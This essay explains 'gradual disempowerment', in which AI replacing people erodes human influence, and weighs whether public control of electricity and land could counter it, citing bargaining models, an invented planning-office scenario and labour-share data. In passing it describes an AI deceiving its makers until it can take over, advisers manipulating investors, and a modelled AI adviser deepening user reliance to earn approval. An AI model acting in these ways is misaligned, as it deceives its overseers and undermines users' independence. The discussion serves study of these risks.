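# Gradual disempowerment by AI, and whether governing electricity and land could counter it

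## What gradual disempowerment means, and what control of resources is supposed to achieve

Gradual disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over society's main systems, chiefly the economy, culture and the state, as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in many small steps. The term comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In their account, nobody has to plan this. Firms, governments and individuals each hand work and decisions to AI because it does them better or more cheaply, and after enough of these choices people can no longer steer the result.

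One possible response is to control the physical resources that AI runs on. Resource governance means using public rules and ownership to determine who may use electricity, land and similar inputs, and on what terms. Governments already do much of this for reasons such as preventing blackouts and keeping factories away from houses. People who write about power grids rarely ask whether the same powers could also preserve human influence.

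In gradual disempowerment, people lose control to AI without a single decisive event or a hostile machine. Every AI system involved could be doing what its owner asked. Engineers who checked each system for deceit might find nothing wrong, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think that making individual systems obey their designers will not be enough. The more familiar fear is a sudden takeover, in which an AI system with aims of its own deceives its makers until it is strong enough to act, and people then lose control within a short time. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the "decisive" picture. She cites the philosopher Toby Ord, for whom an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a decline from which humanity cannot recover) has to be a single decisive event.

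The word "lasting" matters in the definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between how much influence people have and whether its loss is permanent. $H_{\text{agency}}$ measures people's influence in a society at a given time, from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). A low $Q_{\text{agency}}$ means a high estimated probability that the loss is permanent. A country under a dictator would have a low $H_{\text{agency}}$, but many such countries have recovered. The loss becomes an existential concern when people permanently lose the means to regain influence, and an AI system taking over a person's job is not enough to show that this has happened.

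### Influence on purpose, and influence from being needed

Kulveit and colleagues use the example of buying coffee to explain how people influence an economy. A customer in a rich city can count on getting a cup because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas all do their part, mostly for the pay and without thinking of her. Explicit influence is influence that people exert deliberately. For example, the customer can boycott a brand or vote for a party that promises to regulate it, and the baristas can go on strike.

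Most of her influence involves no deliberate act. The café wants her money, and she has money because some employer needs her work. People have this implicit influence because a system needs their work and cooperation. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. It is also large. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and payments for labour have stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century.

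Explicit influence, such as a strike or a boycott, depends on implicit influence. If machines grow, ship and serve the coffee, a strike by baristas doesn't interrupt any of that work. If machines also do the customer's job, the brand loses very little money when she boycotts it.

Societal alignment is the degree to which an economy, state or culture produces what people want. Kulveit and colleagues claim that today's systems have a fair amount of it, not that they are just, and note that markets and states have produced horrors. They argue that even the worst historical systems depended on people, so a system that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. An economy or state that could run without people would lack that limit.

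They distinguish two degrees of loss. Relative disempowerment means losing one's share of influence while living well. In this case, the economy grows fast and people may receive an income from shares or from the state, but AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions and most activity ends up serving AI operations. For culture, they draw a comparison with many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and learning are in some ways livelier than ever, but who remain marginal in the states where they live.

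Absolute disempowerment means losing the ability to secure even basic needs, in an economy that still looks rich. Entertainment and advice from AI might cost almost nothing while housing or heating became unaffordable. Relative disempowerment need not become absolute, but people who have already lost most of their influence would have few ways to prevent that.

### How the idea developed

The worry predates the term "gradual disempowerment". In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described slow endings that he called "whimpers", including one in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or even its core values. He was not writing about AI in particular, but one of his points bears on any policy of restraint. Such a process might take a long time and still depend on near-term choices, because it could prove impossible to halt once it is under way.

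The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz proposed an economic mechanism for disempowerment in 2018. In Kulveit and colleagues' summary, AI that replaces workers and multiplies quickly could compete so hard that people cannot afford necessities, and might leave them too weak to defend their property rights. The case for governing land and energy draws on this argument more than any other.

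Paul Christiano, in *What failure looks like* (2019), was concerned with goals more than prices. Machine learning is good at pursuing whatever people can measure, he argued, and much of what they care about is hard to measure. One of his contrasts is between increasing a person's wealth on paper and increasing that person's effective control over resources. In the slow half of his forecast, people really do get richer for a while as their control weakens. (The other half concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves and could end in a sudden breakdown, so the post is only partly a forerunner.)

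*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a "production web" in a story it presents as fiction. Software first helps managers and then replaces them. Fully automated companies outcompete the rest, and firms in materials, property, construction, utilities and freight begin trading mainly with one another. Quality of life rises in almost every country during this stage. The companies' robotic factories can make nearly anything once they have materials, a few 3D printers, electricity and somewhere to build. By the time people agree that the web no longer serves them, they depend on it too heavily to switch it off, and it goes on to deplete farmland and drinking water. In the story, electricity and building land are among the few things that an economy without people would have to obtain.

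Kasirzadeh drew a general distinction between decisive and "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse. Gradual disempowerment requires neither a trigger nor a collapse, and the systems that people have lost control of may keep working very well. Kulveit and colleagues put their version online in January 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published it that July as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The idea reached a general audience in October 2026 with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

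*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that different accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume AI progress will continue without interruption. This objection matters for resource policy because a shortage of electricity or sites might interrupt that progress. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports great uncertainty about how likely any of these scenarios is.

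### Why electricity and land enter the question

Large AI systems run in data centres, which are buildings or campuses full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. A data centre needs a site, permission to build on it and, in most cases, a grid connection. The connection consists of the lines and transformers that join the site to the public electricity network, and the right to draw power up to an agreed maximum. A large load is a customer, such as an AI data centre, whose demand is big enough to need its own terms and its own grid study. In the study, engineers work out whether the existing lines and power stations can serve the customer without leaving others short. Cheap land with no prospect of a connection is therefore of little use to an AI company unless the company generates its own power there.

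Two units come up constantly in this subject. A megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate at which a customer draws electricity at a given moment. A megawatt-hour (MWh) measures energy, the amount that the customer uses over time. The relation is like that between a car's speed and the distance it covers:

$$\text{energy (MWh)} = \text{average power (MW)} \times \text{time (hours)}$$

A data centre that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh in a day and 876,000 MWh in a year, roughly what 80,000 American homes use.

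A policy can look strict when measured in megawatts and mild when measured in megawatt-hours. Suppose the same data centre agrees to switch off during the 50 hours of the year when the grid is under most strain. This frees the full 100 MW for other customers in those hours, which could prevent a blackout. The data centre gives up 5,000 MWh, or about 0.6% of its yearly energy, so the agreement barely slows its AI work. Neither unit measures how much that work achieves. As better chips and software get more out of each megawatt-hour, a fixed limit on electricity would permit a growing amount of AI.

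Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as the economy produces more. If AI also used these resources more profitably than people do, there would be market pressure to divert them from human purposes. Their proposed remedies include human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI systems owning assets, and taxes on the revenue that AI generates, but not control of electricity and land. The case for that control is inferred from their warning. If AI cannot do without electricity and land, whoever controls them has something that AI's owners need.

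### Three aims and a test

Resource governance could have three aims, and a government might adopt a measure for one of them but justify it by citing another.

A government could try to limit how fast AI expands, for instance by approving fewer grid connections. That would give institutions time to adapt and researchers time to find a more durable solution. Bostrom's point that nobody can halt some processes once they are running is a reason to act early. But Kulveit and colleagues expect measures that restrain AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the temptation to get around it, and if one country restrains itself alone, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people matter least. Christiano also expected states that slowed AI down to fall behind economically and militarily.

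A government could instead aim to keep enough land and electricity for people, by reserving land for farms and housing or by supplying homes and hospitals before data centres when electricity runs short. This would directly address absolute disempowerment. But it could succeed completely without reducing relative disempowerment, since people with secure homes and affordable heating may still have no say in anything else.

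The remaining aim is to use the resources AI needs to give people income and bargaining power. A policy can provide income without bargaining power, which is the ability to withhold something the other side wants. For example, a state that collects rent from data centres and sends every citizen a cheque gives them income but may weaken their bargaining position. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state gains economic leverage over people once they depend on it for support and no longer fund it through their taxes.

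So a resource measure has to preserve people's influence as well as keep them housed and warm.

Suppose a town has a large data centre on its edge. Under one arrangement, every household gets a generous monthly payment, at a rate the national government sets and can change. Under another, the payment is smaller, but the town owns the site, the lease runs out every ten years, and residents vote on whether to renew it. The first arrangement makes residents more comfortable, but only the second gives them a way to refuse the data centre. Even then, they would have little power if the company could move its computing elsewhere within a month, or if a later government could cancel the vote.

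Legal title does not guarantee control either. Christiano imagines investors who still own shares in profitable companies and try to use their profits to affect the world, while their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded. Beren Millidge, in a 2025 essay that Kulveit and colleagues cite, points out that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position.

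Rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource and little from taxing their citizens' work, are a present-day comparison. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and describes most of their citizens as living in abject poverty because the state has no incentive to look after them. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich. Their wealth makes the comparison more useful, because both are monarchies where resource income has paid for fairly high living standards but citizens have little say over who governs them. If a resource policy were judged by living standards alone, such an arrangement would count as a success.

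Some people will think the test too demanding. 80,000 Hours grants that some versions of apparent disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI management, and that humanity might one day choose to hand over control. Making that choice deliberately would itself be an exercise of influence. Losing control by accident is dangerous because people without influence stay comfortable only as long as whoever has it wants them to.

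It is harder to decide whose influence should count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that a single score for human agency does not show how influence is distributed among people. If a handful of landowners or grid officials could veto every data centre, humans would keep some influence in a narrow sense, but the rest of the population would have no more of it than before.

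## How replacing people with AI could remove their influence

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims. In order, they are:

1. People take part in large systems such as economies and governments, and these systems give people roughly what they want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep the systems aligned partly through explicit influence, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems rely on human work and thought.
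3. If the systems rely on people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward results that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of alignment in one can worsen it in others.
6. If several systems drift far enough together, people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

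The argument depends mostly on the claim that people have influence because systems depend on them, and lose it when systems no longer do. If influence came mainly from rights and votes, people could lose their work to automation and still have power. The claim that systems affect one another matters almost as much, because without it a government that still served people could fix an economy that had stopped doing so. If AI turned out no better than people at pursuing harmful rewards, the argument would still hold, but people would lose influence more slowly. The claim that this loss would end in catastrophe has the least support, because even if people lost a lot of influence, the decline could stop well before they were unable to feed themselves.

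*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a blog essay about the paper, agrees with its conclusion but argues that the conclusion does not need all six claims. The essay also makes explicit the paper's assumption that owners will increasingly let AI systems act on their own, because anyone who insists on approving each step will lose to competitors who do not. Without this assumption, every AI system could remain a tool that someone controls, in which case some people would gain power over others but humans as a whole would not lose it.

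### How much being needed is worth

The link between being needed and being well off can be written as a short formula. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models people and AI as two sides bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. An AI that does not care about people leaves them a share only if they supply something it needs or could damage it when bargaining fails. A deal that leaves people better off than they were before AI is possible only if

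$$x < (1 - \theta) + \gamma$$

Here $x$ is the share of resources people need to live as well as they did before AI. The AI's independence, $\theta$, is the fraction of its output it could produce without people. The variable $\gamma$ is the damage people could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the AI's maximum output.

Suppose people need a fifth of all resources. If AI could produce 70% of its output without people, $1 - \theta$ is 0.3 and the condition holds without any threat of destruction. At 90%, people would also have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of what AI can produce. If AI did not need people at all, they would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth. This gets harder as AI grows, because once its output has risen tenfold, a shutdown that removes the same amount of output as before removes only a tenth as large a share. But growth also helps people, because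 better technology shrinks the share of resources they need.

Meeting the condition makes it possible for people to get a good deal but does not guarantee one. An AI in a strong bargaining position could pay people just enough to keep them working, which might be less than they had before. Mohseni also assumes, but does not show, that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable.

In this model, public control of electricity would make AI depend on people in another way, or let people do damage by cutting the supply. Mohseni considers chips and data centres instead, and concludes that whoever controls them has the leverage. If several groups can each supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until none of them gains anything. Regions competing to attract data centres would face much the same problem.

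### Why firms would replace people

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures on firms to adopt AI, the first of which is competition. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) illustrates this pressure with an invented example set in 2030. A new AI system does junior employees' tasks 20% faster and 10% better, and costs $10,000 a year for each job it covers, a saving of at least 80%. A chief executive who likes her staff can keep them, but her competitors will replace theirs. Drago and Laine expect most firms to hire fewer beginners at first, then lay off junior staff, and later replace managers. They call this "pyramid replacement", and admit that regulation, unions and cautious investors could slow it down. The last stage, a firm with no human employees, is the most speculative part of their account.

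People may lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are efficient, but their work reflects human values less than purely human work would, the economy would come to serve what people want less well while people still held the jobs, and employment figures would not show the change.

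AI is also much easier to scale up than a human workforce. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing and run it day and night, while each new engineer takes years to train. Investors therefore have reason to prefer businesses that can grow this way. The copies still need chips, power and a building, so a limit on electricity or sites would act most directly on this pressure to replace people, although Kulveit and colleagues do not draw that conclusion.

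Regulation widens the cost gap between workers and AI. Employers must pay a minimum wage, meet safety standards and make social security contributions, and employees pay income tax. Few equivalent rules or costs apply to an AI system doing the same work. Rules that protect workers can therefore make them more expensive to employ. Governments may also write rules for AI more slowly than firms adopt it.

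The remaining pressure, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, can begin before AI is good enough to do the work. A student who expects software to replace accountants may not train as one, and a firm with the same expectation may stop paying for training. A few years later there are fewer good accountants, which makes automation look more necessary. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes how organisations that cut junior posts save money at once but use up the supply of future experts. It argues that in software development, AI's output still depends heavily on human judgement and maintenance. This pressure may be the hardest to reverse, because a firm can cancel a software contract in a month but can't quickly find people with ten years' experience if nobody trained them.

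### What the state needs from its citizens

Governments have their own reasons to automate. They may fall behind other countries militarily or economically if they don't, and AI could process claims faster and more cheaply than officials. Automation also gives rulers more control, because an AI official that works as intended takes no bribes, builds no rival power base and never refuses an order on grounds of conscience. Honest governments would also want some of these traits in their officials.

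Kulveit and colleagues examine three things that states get from their citizens, beginning with tax revenue. A government that relies on taxes on people's work benefits when they are healthy, educated and productive, so it has a reason to pay for schools and fair courts. It also needs most people to pay without being forced. If AI companies produced most of the output and paid most of the tax, the government would have more reason to look after those companies and less to look after its citizens.

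*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* expresses doubt that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. According to the paper, ordinary people have limited influence even now, and it comes from what they could do if rulers ignored them, including striking, rebelling and no longer being there to do the work. People who pay no income tax keep their votes, so if taxation does support representation, it must do so through the government's total income over many years, not person by person. The main evidence for such an effect is the record of rentier states, which varies a good deal.

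Security forces limit a government's power because they are made up of people. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. They also have families, and a government that treats their part of the population badly enough risks a coup, or an army that stands aside during a revolution. With autonomous weapons and automated surveillance, a government would depend on the consent of far fewer people, and it might detect and break up a protest before it grew. This loss of influence would be especially hard to reverse, because people could no longer use unrest to recover other rights.

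Citizens benefit from having people write, interpret and enforce laws. A judge or benefits clerk can recognise when a rule produces an absurd result, and citizens can read the law, perhaps with a lawyer's help, and argue about it. If AI drafts and interprets legislation, the rules could become so complex that people need AI to understand their own rights. Ministers would still sign the laws but might also depend on AI to understand them.

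*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is more hopeful. AI systems that reliably represented each person could take part in lawmaking that the person cannot follow, which might bring the law closer to people's real interests than occasional elections do. But the paper also suggests that people might not want AI to replace human participation entirely. Even if the laws improved, a citizen who could not follow the debate would have trouble telling whether her AI representative was doing its job.

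### Culture, and how losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas, habits and works of art that compete to spread. Until now they have spread through people, so beliefs that ruined the communities holding them usually disappeared with those communities. AI can write, select and pass on cultural material without people, which weakens this limit on harmful beliefs. An early example, which did little harm, is "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which criticises much of the wider argument, accepts that cultures once had to keep people economically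 productive and that AI could remove this constraint.

A loss of influence in one system can spread to others because systems can harm each other through the same channels that let them correct each other. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence legislation and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising in favour of automation, and the resulting rules would bring it more money for the next campaign. The state and the culture would also face their own incentives to adopt AI, so people could not count on one system staying healthy long enough to repair the others.

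Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to send everyone a monthly payment. This would solve the problem of income, but it would also give the government economic leverage over the citizens it supports. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people who could once rely on the economy to serve them would have to rely on the state, just as the state's own reasons to serve them were weakening.

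Other remedies have the same problem. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read. If citizens respond by making the government more directly democratic, it becomes more exposed to whatever AI-driven culture has led voters to believe. Public control of electricity and land would have this problem too, although Kulveit and colleagues do not discuss that case. The state would gain power over AI companies, and citizens would have to rely on it to use that power on their behalf.

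### Five years in a planning office

A commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' paper wanted more concrete scenarios. In this invented one, the 100 staff of a regional planning office decide where developers may build houses, warehouses and data centres. Residents can object to any application, and an elected council makes the final decision on large sites.

In the first year, applicants wait 14 months for a decision, and families who need homes are angry. The office buys an AI system that reads applications and drafts reports. Planners check every draft and still make every decision. The wait falls to four months.

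Junior planners used to write those drafts, so in the second year the office stops hiring juniors and spends the money on building inspections, without laying anyone off.

In the third year, an audit finds that planners overrule only 3% of the drafts, and that applicants win more appeals in the overruled cases than in the others. The director lets the system approve routine applications by itself, so planners now see only the cases it flags.

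By the fourth year, developers use AI to write applications and residents use it to write objections. The office receives ten times as many of each as before. The staff cannot read them all, so the system sorts the objections and summarises them on a page. Several senior planners retire, and the office has no juniors to promote.

In the fifth year, a company applies to build a large data centre on the last good housing land near a town. Residents object, and the council sympathises. It asks the office for an independent assessment, but the 60 remaining staff have not assessed a large site from scratch for two years and cannot finish before the legal deadline. The system's report recommends approval. The council's lawyers warn that a refusal without a reasoned assessment would probably be overturned on appeal, so the council approves the data centre.

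The residents can still object and the council can still vote, but the office no longer has enough people who can turn a refusal into a decision that survives an appeal. This happened without anyone setting out to weaken the residents, and it didn't require the AI system to be biased towards data centres. A director who had refused the system in the first year would have kept families waiting for homes.

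An AI adviser with the wrong incentives could make this worse. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, analyses an AI that can only give advice and earns a reward whenever its user approves of an answer. If the relationship lasts long enough, the AI earns the most reward by deepening the user's reliance on it. In one worked example, doing so is never worthwhile for the AI in sessions of 15 rounds but is in sessions of 16. These results are mathematical and do not show that existing systems behave this way, but they do show how a short trial could miss a problem that appears when an office keeps the same adviser for years. Clearing the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, but it does not restore what the user has already lost.

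### The intelligence curse

Kulveit and colleagues describe a drift that could leave nobody in charge, while Drago and Laine are more concerned with why the people who stay in charge might stop caring about everyone else. Drago and Laine argue that governments and large companies look after ordinary people because they bring in money through taxes or profits and can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. AI that does people's work removes the financial reason, and if it also automates the security forces, it weakens the threat.

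The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with great natural wealth to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil. An oil state needs some people to run its wells, ministries and army, and it has to plan for when the oil runs out. AI would not run out, and it could eventually do the work of administrators and soldiers too.

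This is a response to the common claim that some jobs will always belong to humans. Parents may well still want human teachers, but a government that gains nothing from an educated workforce has less reason to pay for schools, so the teachers could lose their jobs.

Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions can resist economic incentives for a long time. They cite Norway, which escaped the resource curse through good government and was a stable democracy before it found oil. But they think incentives win in the long run, and they use the history of weapons as evidence. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite held power. Iron was plentiful enough to equip large armies, and power spread more widely.

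They also expect land, energy and data centres to stay valuable in an automated economy, so a landlord or an energy company could earn more than ever while a chain of cafés became irrelevant. Much of the new wealth would go to the owners of these resources, which strengthens the case for public control. But the owners would also have more money to spend on preventing that control, so it would be harder to establish later.

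### Policy myopia

Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting slower problems that do more harm. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that advanced AI would cause people to lose control through this familiar weakness. AI systems that select information to hold people's attention would favor dramatic events. Institutions would move money and staff from prevention to emergencies, and the experts who understood long-term problems would leave. Eventually the institutions could no longer challenge AI recommendations, even those based on values that people had since abandoned.

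Sahoo expresses the loss of expertise as an equation:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha u_t)$$

$C_t$ is an institution's capacity to question and change what AI recommends in year $t$, and $D_t$ is the share of decisions it delegates. $u_t$ is 1 in a year when staff do not use their own judgement and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets $\delta$ at 0.08 and $\alpha$ at 0.09. An institution that delegated everything would therefore lose 17% of its capacity each year and have about 39% left after five years.

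With these values, institutions take 15 to 20 years to pass the point where recovery is feasible. Other plausible values give 8 to 50 years. Sahoo finds that ordinary safeguards, such as a formal register for challenging AI decisions, only delay this, and considers the result robust because it holds under every set of values. But the equation has no term for rebuilding capacity by hiring or training people, so capacity can never rise, and the predicted decline is largely built into the model's assumptions. The rates also come from research on subjects such as outsourcing and skill loss, so the timescales are not forecasts.

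The account is more useful for explaining why a slow loss of control might provoke no response. An electricity regulator hears about a blackout within minutes, but if it were slowly losing the ability to refuse a data centre, that might never become news. Sahoo proposes protecting budgets for long-term work and requiring people to deliberate over major decisions themselves, even when AI is faster. In the planning office, that could mean paying a few planners to assess large sites from scratch every year, so that they can still do it when the council asks.

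### Objections to the argument

The economist Tyler Cowen responded to the paper on gradual disempowerment by asking when humans were ever in control. Present systems have produced wars, slavery and famine, and many people have had almost no say in them. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes his response and agrees that today's institutions often do a terrible job, but replies that people can matter without anyone being in control. Even a dictator has needed people to work and fight. This reply works, but it defends only a minimum level of protection, not the stronger claim that present systems are "fairly aligned". People who have little influence today also have less to lose, at least until they lose that minimum protection.

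People might also be expected to notice what was happening and stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that might slow it down. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. US screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise. The European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy could also produce paths unlike that of the United States.

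Kulveit and colleagues reply that noticing may not be enough, because companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and a country that holds back alone may fall behind. Rising wages could also mislead workers into seeing little reason to resist. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

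The history of resistance makes a smooth, worldwide slide into disempowerment look unlikely. But the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. People will have more power to resist early, which is a reason to secure any control over the resources AI needs before most work is automated.

Cowen also expects "checks and balances forever", with AI systems and their owners too divided to combine against everyone else. But the disempowerment argument does not require them to combine. Competing companies could each replace their staff for their own reasons, and competition would speed this up. Courts and legislatures might still restrain them, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* predicts that law will become a key means of protecting human participation from competitive pressure. In Mohseni's model, such institutions work by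 imposing losses on those who mistreat people, so they help only while those losses stay large compared with what AI can produce. A law that still held after people had lost all leverage would need an enforcer, and if that were an AI system, people would depend on its values. Cowen's objection is strongest where people still run the courts, the police and the inspectorates, and it weakens as they automate these institutions.

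The hardest objection to answer concerns aligned AI, which does what its user wants. If everyone had a very capable aligned assistant, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them keep it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the most convincing versions of the story depend either on misaligned AI or on power concentrating in a few human hands. The podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that if humans own all the AI systems, humans receive the income they earn. Whether ownership would protect people for long is a separate dispute. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that "corrigible" AI, which helps people correct it and change its course, would prevent the problem.

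The usual reply is that competition would push users to give up control even if they meant to keep it. A manager's AI assistant may obey every correction, but each correction takes time, and a rival who lets the AI run the business will move faster. An honest assistant might explain this to her and still have no solution to offer, since she cannot change what her rivals do. This argument is stronger where competition is fierce, as in trading or war, than where people can agree on rules and enforce them.

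Even if the objection is right, aligned AI would protect only the people whose interests it serves. Companies and governments would have aligned AI too, probably more of it than a household could afford, and it would pursue their goals. Mohseni similarly argues that if AI remains a tool, the people who control it take its place in the bargaining model. Once they no longer need everyone else's work, everyone else has to rely on their goodwill or on being able to impose consequences for mistreatment.

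## Checking whether people are already losing influence

The planning office described above would have looked healthy to an outsider for most of its five years. The warning signs were in figures that few offices collect, such as the time since staff last assessed a large site from scratch.

Checking a whole society is just as hard. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future and do not estimate how much of it has already happened. A change should count as evidence of gradual disempowerment only if people are finding it harder to alter what an economy, a culture or a state does, and AI is a likely cause. Heavy use of AI is not enough by itself, because people who could stop using it tomorrow have lost little influence. A fall in wages is not enough either, because it can have many causes.

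### Which indicators exist

Kulveit and colleagues list the indicators they would like somebody to track. Only some of them exist today.

| Indicator | Can anyone measure it now? |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Yes. The US government publishes it every quarter. |
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | No. National accounts have no such category, so AI's earnings appear as its owners' profits. |
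| Large company decisions that AI mostly makes, and AI spending that nobody supervises | No. Firms would have to report them. |
| AI's share of widely consumed content | Partly. Platforms can try to count it, but people and AI often produce work together. |
| How common and how deep relationships between people and AI are | Partly, from surveys and AI companies' own records. |
| Complexity of legislation | Roughly, for example by length. Laws can also grow longer for reasons unrelated to AI. |
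| AI's role in courts, policy-making and security forces | Case by case. Security forces disclose little. |
| Whether votes and consultations still change outcomes | Partly, and only after years of decisions. |

The best-measured indicators are the least closely related to people's influence. Labour's share of income measures how much income goes to workers, and only indirectly reflects whether they could refuse to cooperate. The number of large decisions that companies leave to AI would measure influence directly, but nobody collects it. A statistics office could start by adding a few questions to its existing business surveys, such as whether a person reviews an AI system's purchases before the company pays for them.

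Even with better figures, nobody would know what level should cause alarm. Kulveit and colleagues treat the tipping points as an open research question and note that many of these systems have no outside reference point for measuring how well they serve people.

### Labour's share of income

US employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income in pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is everything that people and companies earn from production in the country. Employees are on track to receive less than half of it in 2026 as a whole, which would be the first such year since records began in 1929.

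Labour's share of GDP has not fallen by a sixth since Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 60% in their 2025 paper. The 49.6% is lower because it covers only employees, while the 60% comes from the Penn World Table, an international dataset that also includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work. If a plumber leaves a company's payroll to set up her own business, her income drops out of the 49.6% but still counts towards the 60%.

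Suppose a country earns $100. Employees get $50, self-employed people get $7 for their work, and the other $43 goes to profits, rent and interest. Labour's share is 50% on the narrow measure and 57% on the broad one, in the same country on the same day. The choice between income and GDP as the total matters much less, since in theory the two are equal. (The Penn World Table begins in 1950, so it cannot by itself support the paper's claim that the share has been stable for over a century.)

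A third measure is better for tracking change over time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labour's share of nonfarm business output at 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The series covers about 76% of GDP and excludes government, non-profit organisations and households.

Most of the decline in US workers' share of national income came before current AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% at the start of 2026. Since 2010, it has mostly been between 54% and 57%. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, dates the start of the fall to 2001 in a speech described in *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026). *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) names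 automation, globalisation and weaker unions as causes. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so AI like it can explain a few percentage points of the decline at most.

Even those few points are hard to interpret. The Bureau first published the second-quarter share as 52.8%, in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. After a routine data revision in September, it reported the third quarter's 53.0% as the lowest on record, so it must have revised the second-quarter figure upwards. The revision was about as large as the changes an observer would be looking for.

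The share does reveal something that wages alone would not. Apart from differences in how statisticians adjust for prices,

$$\text{labour share} = \frac{\text{real pay per hour}}{\text{output per hour}}$$

Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, real pay per hour rose by 1.0% and output per hour by 2.1%, so workers' share of output shrank even though their pay grew. Relative disempowerment would look like this in its early years, because people would be getting richer while the economy came to depend on them less.

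A profit boom can also lower labour's share of income, and the United States is having one. Profits can fall again, and workers can win back some of their share when employers compete for staff. If the share kept falling through several years of labour shortages, that would be much stronger evidence of disempowerment, since firms short of workers would normally have to pay them more. But the share only measures income, and an AI engineer's very high salary counts as labour income, so the share could hold steady while most workers lost bargaining power.

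### Hiring and layoffs

Office work is a sensible place to look first for signs that AI is replacing people, because language models can do much of it. US finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services together employ about 34 million people. They added an average of 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023 and have since lost an average of 19,000 a month, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that their output kept growing as their employment fell. Kulveit and colleagues would expect this pattern.

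The size of the shortfall depends on the baseline. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, compares employment with what it would have been if it had kept growing at its 2015 to 2019 rate of 1.9% a year. He finds about 3 million jobs missing, a shortfall of about 8%. According to Axios, employment in the same sectors fell by only 1.9% from its peak in November 2022 to February 2026.

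Counts of layoffs that companies attribute to AI would miss any jobs that firms eliminate by not filling vacancies. The companies' explanations are also unreliable. An executive might credit AI rather than admit that sales are weak, or might leave AI out to avoid bad publicity.

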